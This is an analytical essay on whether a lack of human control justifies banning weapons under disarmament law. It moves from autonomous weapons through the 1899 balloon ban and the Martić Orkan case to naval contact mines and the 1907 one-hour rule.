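# Human control as a ground for banning weapons in international disarmament law

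## The argument and the law it draws on

States have banned or restricted several kinds of weapon partly because their users cannot control them. A soldier who buries a landmine does not choose who will step on it, and an army that releases a disease cannot control how far it spreads. Some governments and campaign groups argue that the same reason applies to weapons that select their own targets, and that states should therefore ban or at least restrict them.

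Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic made this argument in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, an April 2016 memorandum to diplomats. They cited the existing bans on mines and on chemical and biological weapons as precedents, and asked for a treaty against developing, producing or using "fully autonomous weapons". They conceded that no arms treaty contains the phrase "meaningful human control", the standard they wanted states to adopt, but claimed that the idea is already present. Their case therefore rests on states' reasons for the older bans, which are harder to establish than the wording of the treaties. Human Rights Watch wrote only that worry about control motivated those bans "in part".

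The diplomats were delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols prohibit or restrict particular weapons that states regard as excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They now do so through a Group of Governmental Experts, which drafts text and works by consensus. In *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, Travers (2026) described their task for 16–20 November 2026 as deliberating on a possible basis for a future instrument.

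An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the weapon's sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signature. It applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of target, such as a type of military vehicle. The user chooses when and where to activate the weapon, but not the particular object it hits or the exact moment of the strike. The weapon may or may not use artificial intelligence. The definition excludes a missile that steers itself to a ship an operator has already picked, because only the steering is autonomous. It also excludes software that only advises a commander.

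In 2016 Human Rights Watch defined its category differently, as weapons that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Accepting that definition means accepting that the weapons lack such control, which is much of what is being debated. The ICRC's wording leaves the question open. A weapon can select its own target while its user limits the area, duration and type of target so tightly that the outcome is largely predictable. The dispute is over whether such limits give the user enough control.

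### Five things "control" can mean

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that Human Rights Watch quoted in the memorandum, takes control to cover "when, where and how weapons are used", along with the choice of target and the effects. That description runs together several abilities, and the user of a weapon can have one of them and lack another. Five are worth keeping apart. A rifle bullet shows the differences:

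- Control over aim is the user's ability to determine what or whom a weapon strikes. A competent shot with a rifle has it, if imperfectly, since bullets miss.
- Control over timing is the user's ability to determine when a weapon goes off. The rifle fires when the shooter pulls the trigger.
- Containment is the user's ability to keep a weapon's effects within a foreseeable area and period. A bullet can ricochet or pass through its target, but it does its damage along one path and within seconds.
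- Recall is the user's ability to stop a weapon or make it harmless after release. Nobody can recall a bullet.
- Control over the decision is a person's judgement that an attack on this target is permissible now. A soldier who looks at a figure through the sights, sees a weapon and no raised hands, and then fires has made that judgement.

Nobody proposes to ban rifles on the ground that a bullet cannot be recalled. This inability matters little because hardly anything can change in the second or so between trigger and impact, but it would matter far more in a weapon that stayed active for a week. The absence of one kind of control is therefore not enough on its own to justify banning a weapon. Much depends on how long the weapon remains dangerous and which other kinds of control its user keeps.

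Control over the decision to attack is also distinct from the ability to predict the outcome. Suppose a weapon always struck tanks of one model and nothing else. Its user could foresee the result as well as any rifleman, but nobody would have judged that destroying a particular tank at that moment was lawful. The crew might be surrendering, for example. Human Rights Watch wanted human control over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations", and a reliable prediction about the operation as a whole would not meet that demand.

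### General rules and treaties on named weapons

The argument draws on international humanitarian law and disarmament law. International humanitarian law governs how armies fight, including whom and what they may target and how they must protect civilians. It applies to every weapon, including those invented after states wrote the rules. Disarmament law consists of treaties that ban or restrict particular weapons, often covering their production, stockpiling and transfer as well as their use.

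Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, notes that few weapons are illegal in all circumstances and that two general principles limit the rest. One is directed against weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. It has little to do with control, because a laser built to blind people is cruel however well its operator aims it. The other is directed against indiscriminate weapons, and it does concern control. A weapon is indiscriminate if its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective (roughly, something that helps the enemy fight and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage) or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.

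The two bodies of law differ in what an objector must prove. Under a general rule, anyone who objects to a weapon has to show that its actual accuracy and effects break the rule. Under the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, nobody has to prove this about a particular model of antipersonnel mine. If the mine fits the treaty's definition, a state party may not use, produce, stockpile or transfer it. This makes the ban clearer, but a treaty binds only the states that join it.

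Existing law already covers autonomous weapons in part. The ICRC explains that an autonomous weapon that was also a biological or chemical weapon would violate the conventions on those weapons, and that every autonomous weapon is subject to the general rules. But apart from the treaties on mines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons, no treaty singles out a weapon for selecting its own targets. Supporters of a ban want a new treaty on a specific weapon, based on a reason that belongs to the general rules.

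The argument linking indiscriminate effects to a lack of human control has some judicial support. In its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice observed that humanitarian law had prohibited certain weapons at a very early stage "because of their indiscriminate effect on combatants and civilians", a remark that the ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* cites. However, the Court was speaking of effects and did not take the further step of connecting them to a lack of human control.

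### Article 51(4): weapons nobody can direct, effects nobody can limit

The main treaty text on indiscriminate attacks is Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 agreement that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It defines three kinds of attack as indiscriminate: (a) attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective; (b) attacks with a weapon or tactic "which cannot be directed at a specific military objective"; and (c) attacks with a weapon or tactic "the effects of which cannot be limited" as the law requires. All three kinds, according to the closing words of Article 51(4), are of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction.

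Limb (a) concerns the attacker's conduct, whatever the weapon. Limb (b) concerns weapons so inaccurate, or so constructed, that even a careful user could not choose what they hit. Limb (c) covers a weapon that may hit its intended target and still be unlawful because of its later effects. The ICRC's example, taken from a US Air Force pamphlet, is a biological weapon that an attacker might direct at a military target but whose effects then escape the attacker's control, so that it breaches limb (c) but not limb (b).

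Limb (c) is the vaguer of the two tests. The ICRC presents it as a matter of logic, since a law that requires limits on effects must rule out weapons whose effects nobody can limit. It then admits that this reasoning "begs the question as to what those limitations are". It draws its answer from state practice, which points to weapons whose effects are uncontrollable in time and space and likely to strike soldiers and civilians alike. The CCW's 1980 protocol on mines and booby-traps and the amended version of 1996 both repeat the definition of indiscriminate attacks but omit limb (c).

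Limb (b) concerns control over a weapon's aim, and limb (c) concerns containment of its effects. Neither mentions timing or recall, although timing and recall can matter indirectly. A weapon that goes off at an unknown moment will hit whoever is there, and an owner who can switch a weapon off can cut its effects short.

Neither limb mentions a person, and the words "cannot be directed" leave open who or what does the directing. A defender of autonomous weapons can say that a sensor which reliably picks out enemy tanks does direct the weapon at military objectives, perhaps better than a frightened gunner would. The ICRC holds that the duties in this area of law fall on human beings, some of them expressly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and that people cannot delegate the legal assessment to a machine process. That is a plausible reading of the law as a whole, but it depends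 on provisions outside Article 51(4). Taken alone, the paragraph gives solid support for prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot tell a tank from a bus, but much weaker support for prohibiting those that hit military objectives without a person having made the decision.

States adopted Article 51 by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it, arguing that the "very complexity" of paragraph 4 would seriously hamper defence against an invader. It entered no reservation to the provision, however, when it later ratified the Protocol. Mexico thought the article so essential that no state should be able to make reservations to it.

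The definition now applies well beyond the states that joined the treaty because it is part of customary law, the rules that bind states because they follow them in practice and accept them as law. The ICRC lists it as Rule 12 in its study of customary law, applies it to civil wars as well as wars between states, and found no official practice to the contrary. The study's evidence includes the practice of India and the United States, neither of which is a party to the Protocol.

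Rule 71 of the same study prohibits the use of weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate", in the wording that Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical aid organisation, gives in its guide to humanitarian law. In its commentary on Rule 12, the ICRC traces Rule 71 to limb (b), the one on aim, but its 2026 paper states the prohibition more widely, to include weapons whose effects nobody can limit. The wider version seems right, or at least harmless. If nobody can ever limit a weapon's effects as the law requires, each attack with it is unlawful under limb (c) anyway.

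### Unlawful weapons and unlawful attacks

A soldier who fires a rifle into a crowded market without picking a target commits an indiscriminate attack, but the rifle remains a lawful weapon. Rule 71 instead covers weapons that are indiscriminate however conscientious the user is.

The scope of the prohibition depends on how strict the test is. The ICRC's test is demanding, since an autonomous weapon is exempt from the prohibition only if its users can comply with the law "in all of the normal or expected circumstances of their use". A more lenient test would prohibit a weapon only if its users could not comply in any normal circumstances. Many weapons might pass the lenient test but fail the ICRC's, such as those that could be used lawfully against warships on the open sea but not in a city. A military's plans for a weapon also matter somewhat under the ICRC's test, because "expected" circumstances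 depend partly on those plans.

A weapon that is lawful by design can still be used in an unlawful attack. The ICRC gives the example of an autonomous weapon that engages a certain type of enemy troop carrier. Activating it would be an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, or did not know what else, besides enemy vehicles, might set off a strike.

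A ban is the natural response to a weapon that is unlawful in itself, because no instruction to commanders can make its use lawful. If the problem is where and how people use the weapon, limits on place, duration and type of target may be enough. Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons as a category. The ICRC recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and restricting all others.

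States do not have to prove that a weapon is unlawful in itself before they ban it, however. The ICRC recounts that states first adopted restrictions and precautions for landmines and later banned antipersonnel mines completely. A treaty can ban a weapon that some armies might have used lawfully in some places. The precedents are therefore more useful to supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons, who need not show that every such weapon breaks the general rules, but they are weaker evidence of what those rules already require.

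### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states parties to check new weapons against these rules before using them. According to the text published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

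The words "some or all" include both weapons that are unlawful in themselves and lawful weapons that have unlawful uses. A reviewer can approve a weapon of the second kind with conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns. The review must also cover any other rule of international law that applies to the state, including the disarmament treaties it has joined. The ICRC published a guide to conducting these reviews in January 2006.

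Autonomous weapons are harder to review. A reviewer has to anticipate what the weapon will do in its normal or expected use, and the ICRC concludes that the system must be understandable, predictable and explainable for the review to be effective. States must also conduct a fresh review when a modification alters a weapon's function or effects. For the ICRC, this includes changes that machine learning produces in how a system selects or engages targets. A weapon that kept learning in the field could therefore, in principle, change so much that its original approval no longer covered it.

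A more basic limit is that each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 provides for no international reviewer. The ICRC thinks a rigorous review under existing law should already stop the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons and lead to restrictions on others. But it acknowledges that states disagree about which limits that law imposes, so two conscientious reviewers could reach opposite verdicts on the same system. Partly for this reason, it considers reviews essential but no substitute for limits that states agree on.

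## Weapons that cannot be aimed

Every weapon has some dispersion, meaning that its shots scatter around the point the user aims at. A good rifleman's shots may land within a hand's breadth of each other, while an unguided rocket fired from fifty kilometres away can land a kilometre from its aim point. The law tolerates ordinary misses, but the objection begins when the scatter is so wide, relative to the target, that the user is in effect choosing a neighbourhood to hit and leaving the exact point of impact to chance.

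### The balloon ban of 1899

The Hague peace conference of 1899 produced an early treaty based on this objection. Russia, which had called the conference, proposed a ban on dropping explosives from balloons, and the delegates adopted a weaker version on 29 July. The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,1)* barred its parties for five years from dropping explosives or firing projectiles from balloons, and extended the ban to "other new methods of a similar nature". It applied only to wars between its parties, and ceased to apply if a non-party joined the war. The text does not mention aim, so the reason for the ban has to be found in the debates.

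Armies' balloons at the time had no engines and drifted with the wind. When Austria besieged Venice in 1849, it launched small balloons carrying bombs, and some of them drifted back over the Austrian lines. Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, found no record of anyone bombing from a balloon, or testing the idea, between the mid-1850s and the conference.

Captain Crozier, the American military delegate, made the argument about aim most directly. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), an article by the US military lawyer Colonel Ted Richard, quotes his official report. Crozier wrote that balloons "cannot be used with any accuracy". Their bombs might therefore hit people "entirely disconnected from any conflict", and harming them would be "of no practical advantage" to the attacker. His humanitarian and military objections both depended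 on this inaccuracy.

Russia wanted a permanent ban, and a sub-commission voted for one. Crozier objected that the delegates were proposing to "prohibit forever" a weapon none of them had experience using. He suggested five years instead. The sub-commission never voted on his amendment, but he reintroduced it in the full commission in June and won. Colonel Gilinsky of Russia asked for at least ten years, then gave way so that the decision would be unanimous. General Mounier of France had supported the time limit because better balloons might become "a practical and lawful means of waging war". In *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, Holls (1900), another American delegate, explains that the limit preserved "liberty of action" in case inventors made progress.

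Santos-Dumont had already flown motor-driven airships, Count Zeppelin had started building one, and the US government had given Samuel Langley $50,000 to develop an aeroplane that could carry a man.

Later writers disagree about Crozier's role. A. Pearce Higgins, in a commentary on the Hague conferences, credited him with a "strenuous attempt" to make the ban permanent, but Royse counted the Americans among the most active opponents of a permanent ban. Royse is almost certainly right, because Holls, who was there, records that the full committee adopted the five-year limit on Crozier's motion.

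Royse also argued, more cynically, that states gave up balloon bombing because it was useless to them. The same delegates had refused to limit guns, powders or muskets. Crozier himself told them that when they had declined to restrict a weapon, they had done so to safeguard its "efficacy", "even at the risk of increasing suffering".

It is hard to say how much of the ban Royse's explanation accounts for, because inaccuracy made balloons both useless and dangerous to civilians, and a delegate moved by either concern would have voted the same way. But the time limit does rule out some other motives as the main reason. General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands denounced "infernal machines which seem to fall from the sky" and thought that an attack nobody could guard against resembled treachery. That objection applies just as well to an accurate bomber, so if it had been the main reason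 for the ban, reconsidering after five years would have made little sense. A five-year ban does make sense if the delegates objected to what balloons could not yet do.

### What happened once airships could be steered

The 1899 ban on launching projectiles from balloons expired on 4 September 1905, according to *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, a page in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu. By 1907, when states met again at The Hague, airships had engines and crews could steer them.

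Belgium proposed to renew the ban. A press report from that August, the United Press Association's *The Peace Convention*, gives the committee vote as thirty in favour and five against, with nine abstentions. France and Russia were among the five. Germany had made its support conditional on unanimity, so their opposition released it from that commitment. The renewed declaration was to last until the close of a third peace conference. That conference never met, so the declaration is still formally in force. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it, and France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia never joined. The Lieber Institute article points out that Britain and the United States had negligible air forces at the time, while France, which led the field, opposed renewal.

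The conference also adopted a French proposal to amend the article in the rules of land warfare that forbade the bombardment of undefended towns. The delegates inserted the words "by any means whatsoever" so that the article would cover attacks from the air. This gave the states that wanted air forces a rule that restricted targets instead of a weapon.

When Italy went to war with Turkey in 1911, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the House of Commons that Italy had not signed the declaration (Hansard, 1911). The following March, a newspaper dispatch summarised in *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey* described a bomb dropped from a balloon over the town of Zanzour, near Tripoli. It fell into a street, killing four people and wounding ten, all non-combatants.

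A ban based on a lack of control can therefore lapse when control improves, and may lapse too early. An airship that can fly to a town and back is useful even if its crew is unlikely to hit a chosen building. The leading air powers withdrew their support once airships became useful to them, well before bombing became safe for the people below. The Zanzour bomb did what Crozier had said balloon bombs would do, though one newspaper dispatch proves little about bombing accuracy in general. Opponents of autonomous weapons run a similar risk if they rely on the claim that such weapons hit the wrong things. Sensors will improve, and a government that wants the weapons will probably declare the problem solved too soon.

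Britain and Japan revived free balloons as weapons in the Second World War. The US War Department declared in May 1942 that the 1907 declaration "is not binding and will not be observed", since several of the countries at war had never joined it, but American forces did not use attack balloons. Britain sent balloons trailing wires into Germany to short-circuit power lines. Some drifted into neutral countries, and one caused a train collision in Sweden. Japan released about 9,000 balloons carrying bombs towards North America. Most never arrived, and only one killed anybody. Its victims were a pregnant woman and five Sunday school pupils on an outing in Oregon.

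The armed balloons that Ukraine has recently sent into Russia are a harder case. They do not appear to be steerable, but they carry satellite positioning and radio equipment, which in theory allows an operator to release the bomb on command. The operator cannot choose the balloon's path but can wait until it passes over a target, so control over timing partly makes up for the lack of control over aim. How much depends on how far a bomb strays as it falls from a great height. Neither Russia nor Ukraine is a party to the 1907 declaration. The United States and China are, and Richard advises Washington to withdraw because the new balloons may be useful and the declaration might restrict their use.

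### "Non-directed" and "blind" weapons

The Second World War brought mass bombing, long-range rockets and the atomic bomb, and the Red Cross began to object to inaccurate weapons as a class. In 1946, a preliminary meeting of national Red Cross societies recommended banning the use of atomic energy in war. The ICRC proposed widening the ban to cover all "non-directed" weapons, and the International Red Cross Conference in Stockholm agreed in 1948. Its resolution asked states to renounce the use of atomic energy in war, along with non-directed weapons that "cannot be aimed with precision" or that devastate wide areas indiscriminately.

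The ICRC then took the request to governments. In its appeal of 5 April 1950, *Atomic weapons and non-directed missiles*, it asked the signatories of the new Geneva Conventions to agree to ban atomic weapons and, more broadly, every kind of "non-directed" missile. The ICRC argued that the law of war assumes that attackers can distinguish combatants from non-combatants, and that these weapons make this impossible because they "will not spare hospitals, prisoner of war camps and civilians".

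This argument combines two problems that the law later separated. The first is inaccuracy. A long-range rocket of the 1940s might do limited damage, but nobody could predict where it would land. The second is containment. An atomic bomb can land exactly where the crew intends and still destroy everything around it (a later section deals with nuclear weapons and the ICRC's Draft Rules of 1956). The word "non-directed" was also a poor choice. If it meant "unguided", it would have covered every artillery shell and rifle bullet, since neither can change course after firing. The Stockholm wording, "cannot be aimed with precision", describes the complaint better, but it does not specify how much precision is enough.

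No treaty on non-directed missiles followed. In 1969 the ICRC discussed such weapons, also called "blind" weapons, again in a report on reaffirming and developing the law of armed conflict. Some of the experts it had consulted wanted to ban particular weapons by name, while others preferred to state general principles.

The balloon declaration had already shown that a ban on a named device goes out of date as the device changes, and that the states that own the device have to agree to the ban. The delegates of 1899 had tried to allow for change by adding "other new methods of a similar nature", and the German delegate wanted the word "new" there so that nobody could apply the ban to weapons already in service. A general principle does not go out of date in this way, but somebody still has to apply it to each weapon.

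In 1977 states adopted the general rule in Article 51(4)(b) against weapons that cannot be aimed, and they later banned some inaccurate weapons by name, including most cluster munitions. The general rule sets no limit in metres, so judges had to decide how it applied to measured distances when an international court tried Milan Martić for rocket attacks on Zagreb.

### Rockets over Zagreb

Martić was president of the Republic of Serbian Krajina, a breakaway Serb state on Croatian territory. On 1 May 1995 Croatia launched an offensive against part of it, and Martić responded by ordering rocket attacks on the Croatian capital. The rockets struck on the morning of 2 May, without warning, and again at midday on 3 May. They killed seven people and injured 214. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, convicted him in 2007.

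The weapon was the M-87 Orkan, a launcher for unguided rockets with a maximum range of 50 kilometres. The trial judgment, ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2007), describes how it works. The rocket opens 800 to 1,000 metres above the target area and ejects 288 bomblets, which explode on impact. Each bomblet contains 420 pellets, so one rocket scatters about 121,000 of them, and each pellet can kill within ten metres. The bomblets cover about two hectares. The crews fired from 47 to 51 kilometres away, at the limit of the weapon's range, where the rocket may be off by about 1,000 metres in any direction before it opens.

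According to a report by the Krajina army, the crews fired at the Ministry of Defence, the Presidential Palace and Zagreb's airport on 2 May. The judges found that, of these targets, they hit only the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park.

An artillery expert, Jožef Poje, had worked out the dispersion from the weapon's own firing tables. At 49 kilometres, he testified, the rockets spread over an ellipse that reaches 972 metres from its centre in one direction and 1,032 metres in the other. A witness put the Ministry of Defence complex at 300 by 400 metres. These figures are enough for a rough comparison:

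| | Area |
|---|---|
| Ellipse over which the rockets spread (π × 972 m × 1,032 m) | about 315 hectares |
| Ministry of Defence complex (300 m × 400 m) | 12 hectares |
| Ground covered by one rocket's bomblets | about 2 hectares |

Shots normally cluster towards the centre of the ellipse. If the rockets followed a bell-shaped distribution, with about 99 per cent of them opening inside the ellipse, a rocket aimed at the middle of the complex would have had roughly a one in six chance of opening above it. Five rockets out of six would have opened over some other part of the city. If a rocket were equally likely to open anywhere in the ellipse, the chance would be 12 in 315, or about one in 26, but that estimate is too pessimistic because it ignores the clustering.

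The table also shows that the ministry was so hard to hit because of the rocket's own scatter, not the spread of its bomblets. The ministry complex was six times the size of the area covered by one rocket's bomblets, so a cluster warhead that opened in the right place could have landed almost entirely on the target. An ordinary explosive warhead on the same rocket would have missed just as often, but each miss would have been less lethal.

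On appeal, Martić offered a different figure, from a memorandum by UN military observers that gave the typical dispersion as an ellipse of 180 by 165 metres. In *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2008), the ICTY Appeals Chamber rejected this figure for good reasons: the memorandum did not explain how it was calculated, and dispersion depends on the firing range, among other things. The Chamber's additional point, that even a pattern of this size would hardly make the trial finding unreasonable, is less convincing. Such an ellipse covers at most nine hectares, so most rockets aimed at the centre of the ministry complex would have opened above it. However, the appeal judges were asking only whether a reasonable court could have reached the finding, and the presidential palace may have been a smaller target.

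### Did the tribunal condemn the weapon or the way Martić used it?

Parts of the trial judgment can be read as finding the weapon itself unlawful. The judges called the Orkan "an indiscriminate weapon", a phrase with no qualification. They also considered it irrelevant whether there were military targets in Zagreb, "in light of the nature of the M-87 Orkan". On this reading, the Orkan is unlawful wherever anyone fires it, and a state reviewing it under Article 36 of the Protocol should reject it.

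Other parts of the judgment point to the way Martić used the Orkan. The judges based their finding on the weapon's characteristics together with "the firing range in this specific instance". They noted that its error grows with distance and that its main military purpose is to attack soldiers and armoured vehicles. Poje testified that it was not intended for populated areas, which implies that it was intended for use elsewhere. The ICTY appeal judges summarised the trial finding as one that the Orkan "was used as an indiscriminate weapon", and they upheld it as a finding about "the circumstances of the case". On this reading, an army could still lawfully fire the Orkan at a tank column in open country from twenty kilometres away.

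The narrower reading is better because the judges were trying Martić for attacking civilians and did not need to decide whether the Orkan was unlawful everywhere. Its inaccuracy mattered as evidence of his intent. If he knew that the rockets could not hit the ministry and fired them into a city anyway, the court could infer that he was targeting the city's population. When the tribunal reviewed the charges eleven years earlier, in ICTY's *Rule 61 Decision* (1996), it observed that no formal provision forbade cluster bombs and turned to the general rules on attacks instead.

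The narrower reading has one difficulty. A rocket that strays by a kilometre literally cannot be directed at a specific objective, whether that is a tank in an empty desert or a ministry in Zagreb. The presence of civilians matters because the closing words of Article 51(4) concern attacks that strike soldiers and civilians alike, and a missed shot in an empty desert hits no civilians.

Martić also argued that he lacked the military knowledge to foresee what the rockets would do. The judges did not believe him, and they added that by 3 May the press and television had shown everyone the results of the first attack. *Unacceptable Risk* (2015), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, sums this up in its heading on the Zagreb attacks, "An indiscriminate weapon with predictable effects". Anyone with the firing tables could have predicted that most of the rockets would miss the ministry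 and hit the city around it, even though nobody could have predicted which street a rocket would hit. A commander who cannot control a weapon's aim can still foresee the harm, and the tribunal held Martić responsible for it.

### How inaccurate is too inaccurate?

Neither the treaties nor the Martić judgments set a maximum error. Another trial chamber of the same tribunal tried to set one in a case about Croatian shelling of Serb-held towns in August 1995. It treated shells that landed within 200 metres of a military target as shots at that target, and shells that landed further away as evidence of an unlawful attack. The appeal judges rejected this approach in ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač* (2012) because the trial judges had not derived the 200 metres from any evidence. The trial chamber had used the figure to infer what the gunners were aiming at, not to decide whether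 their guns were lawful, but the case still shows how hard it is to defend a single number.

A single numerical limit on error would probably be a mistake. An error of 200 metres is tolerable when the target is a large military airfield in the countryside, but not when it is one house in a terrace. The importance of an error depends on its size relative to the target and to the distance to the nearest civilians. All of these can change from one attack to the next, even with the same weapon.

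A weapon that cannot hit its target does not become lawful because other armies use similar weapons or because its owner has nothing better. Martić argued that many armies had used similar weapons and that his forces' only other rocket system, the Luna, was more powerful, but the Appeals Chamber dismissed both points as irrelevant. By the same logic, the invention of guided shells does not by itself make an old howitzer a weapon that "cannot be directed", although a commander who has both guided and unguided shells may have a duty to use the guided ones in a town.

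Under any of these approaches, very few weapons are so inaccurate that nobody could direct them at a military objective in any normal use. The free balloons of 1899 were that inaccurate, since their users could not even choose which side of the front line the bombs would fall on, and so were the balloons that Japan released across the Pacific. The Orkan is a much more typical inaccurate weapon. Its users can comply with the law if they fire from close enough and keep away from towns. The ICRC's stricter test, which covers all normal or expected circumstances, might prohibit it if an army planned to use it against cities, but not if the army kept to the purpose that Poje described. For weapons of this kind, the general rule limits where and from how far away an army may fire but does not require anyone to give them up, so states that want to ban them have to agree on a treaty that names them.

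## Weapons set off by their victims: sea mines and landmines

A victim-activated mine is set off by the presence, proximity or contact of the person or vehicle it harms. It hardly ever misses, because it explodes beside whoever disturbs it, but its user has no control over the timing. The people who laid it may be asleep, in another country or long dead when it explodes, and since they do not choose the moment, they do not choose the victim either. A command-detonated mine, by contrast, explodes when an operator fires it.

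The classic naval contact mine has soft lead horns, each with a glass tube of acid inside. When a ship's hull bends a horn, the tube breaks and the acid runs into a dry battery, which then produces the current that fires the detonator. An influence mine can fire without contact. Its sensors pick up a ship's magnetic field, the noise of its engines or the slight drop in water pressure under its moving hull, and the mine fires when the readings pass a threshold. In a pressure mine on land, weight on a plate releases a striker into the detonator. A few kilograms can set off an anti-personnel mine, while an anti-vehicle mine usually needs more than a hundred.

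The people who lay mines still choose the place and the trigger, and the trigger crudely limits what can set the mine off. A small wooden boat may not set off a magnetic mine, and a pedestrian is too light to set off a pressure plate designed for vehicles. But a school bus will set off that plate as readily as an army lorry of the same weight.

### The one-hour rule of 1907

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies mined the waters around Port Arthur, a Russian-held harbour on the coast of neutral China. Many mines broke their moorings and drifted. According to Just Security's *Legal and Operational Issues in the Strait of Hormuz*, a legal analysis from March 2026, the mines killed hundreds of civilians well after the fighting ended. At the Hague conference of 1907, China's delegate said they had killed five to six hundred of his countrymen.

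The conference responded with Hague Convention VIII, which restricts automatic submarine contact mines but does not ban them. In the preamble, the delegates conceded that "the existing position of affairs makes it impossible to forbid" these weapons. Article 1 contains three prohibitions.

The first concerns unanchored contact mines, which drift with the current. A navy may lay them only if they become harmless within an hour "after the person who laid them ceases to control them". This limit allows a warship fleeing a stronger one to drop mines in its pursuer's path, while making the sea safe again soon afterwards.

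The second prohibition covers anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose. An anchored mine that stays in place may remain live, but Article 3 of the Convention imposes some weaker duties on belligerents. They must take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping and "do their utmost" to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zones, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit".

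The third prohibition covers torpedoes that do not become harmless after they miss. The crew firing a torpedo chooses both the target and the moment of firing, so the objection must be to what happens after a miss. A live torpedo left floating is in effect a drifting mine.

The most natural reading of "control" in the one-hour rule is that a sailor controls a floating mine while he can watch it and recover it. The word cannot have meant control over timing, because an automatic contact mine explodes when a ship hits it, even if the sailor who laid it is watching from a boat fifty metres away. He can only warn ships off or haul the mine back in. The original French, printed beside the English in the American edition of the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), refers to a person who has "perdu le contrôle", and *contrôle* in French often means checking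 or supervision. Article 3 likewise refers to mines that cease to be under surveillance. The rule is therefore about being able to recall the mine and limiting how long it stays dangerous.

Human Rights Watch cites the clause as the earliest appearance of human control in disarmament law, and takes it to imply that such mines become unacceptably dangerous without human control. That reading is fair for drifting mines, because the delegates treated the danger to others as intolerable once human supervision ended, or at least within an hour of that. But they did not require anyone to decide which ship a mine should sink, and they let navies leave anchored mines unattended. The clause is therefore a good precedent for requiring users to keep control of a weapon or have it disarm itself, but it gives little support for requiring a human decision before each attack.

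### Gaps in the Convention

The rule did not bind all the states that mattered most to it. Japan signed the Convention, but Russia, which had laid many of the mines off Port Arthur, and China, whose people had died from them, did not. France and Germany signed with a reservation to Article 2, which forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". The article was weak even without reservations, because a navy could always claim a second purpose. Britain thought the Convention too permissive and declared that it remained free to contest practices the text did not prohibit.

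The Convention also allowed states whose mines did not yet meet the standard to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. It covers only contact mines, so Article 1 did not literally apply to the magnetic mines that Germany began laying in British waters in 1939.

Article 7 weakened the Convention more than any of this because, like the balloon declaration of 1899, it made the Convention apply only if every belligerent was a party. Russia had not joined and was a belligerent from the start of the First World War, so the Convention never formally governed that war. Germany mined the approaches to the English coast in August 1914. Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area that November, and in 1918 American and British ships laid some 70,000 mines between Orkney and Norway. The two world wars left an estimated 160,000 mines in the Baltic. A multinational operation has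 been clearing them since 1997 but has dealt with only a fifth, according to Just Security.

Parts of the Convention apply despite these gaps because they have become customary law, which has no all-participation clause. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken customary law when it mined Nicaraguan harbours without giving notice. The San Remo Manual, a restatement of naval law that a group of lawyers and naval officers published in 1994, repeats the one-hour rule and extends it to all free-floating mines, including influence mines. The manual is not a treaty, but navies consult it.

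### Mines in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Turkish and Romanian navy teams disposed of several drifting mines in the Black Sea. A much larger incident followed in 2026, during the war of the United States and Israel against Iran. Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded*, written that April, describes reports that Iran used small, fast boats to mine the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. The boats apparently laid the mines in the dark and without recording their positions, and some of the mines reportedly drifted.

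Clearing the shipping lanes in the Strait of Hormuz took four and a half months. On 27 August the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, announced that his forces had cleared the established lanes. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz*, points out that Cooper claimed less than President Trump, who had said two days earlier that all mines in the strait's international waters were gone. On 27 August the Joint Maritime Information Center was still warning ships about drifting or uncharted mines in and near the lanes.

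Hague VIII applies differently to different kinds of mine. If Iran set contact mines adrift, the one-hour rule covers them. If anchored contact mines broke loose, they should have become harmless at once. Neither clause covers an influence mine on the seabed. Reports of mines drifting from their original positions suggest that at least some belong in the first two groups. A mine still dangerous in August had not become harmless within the hour that the rule for drifting mines allows.

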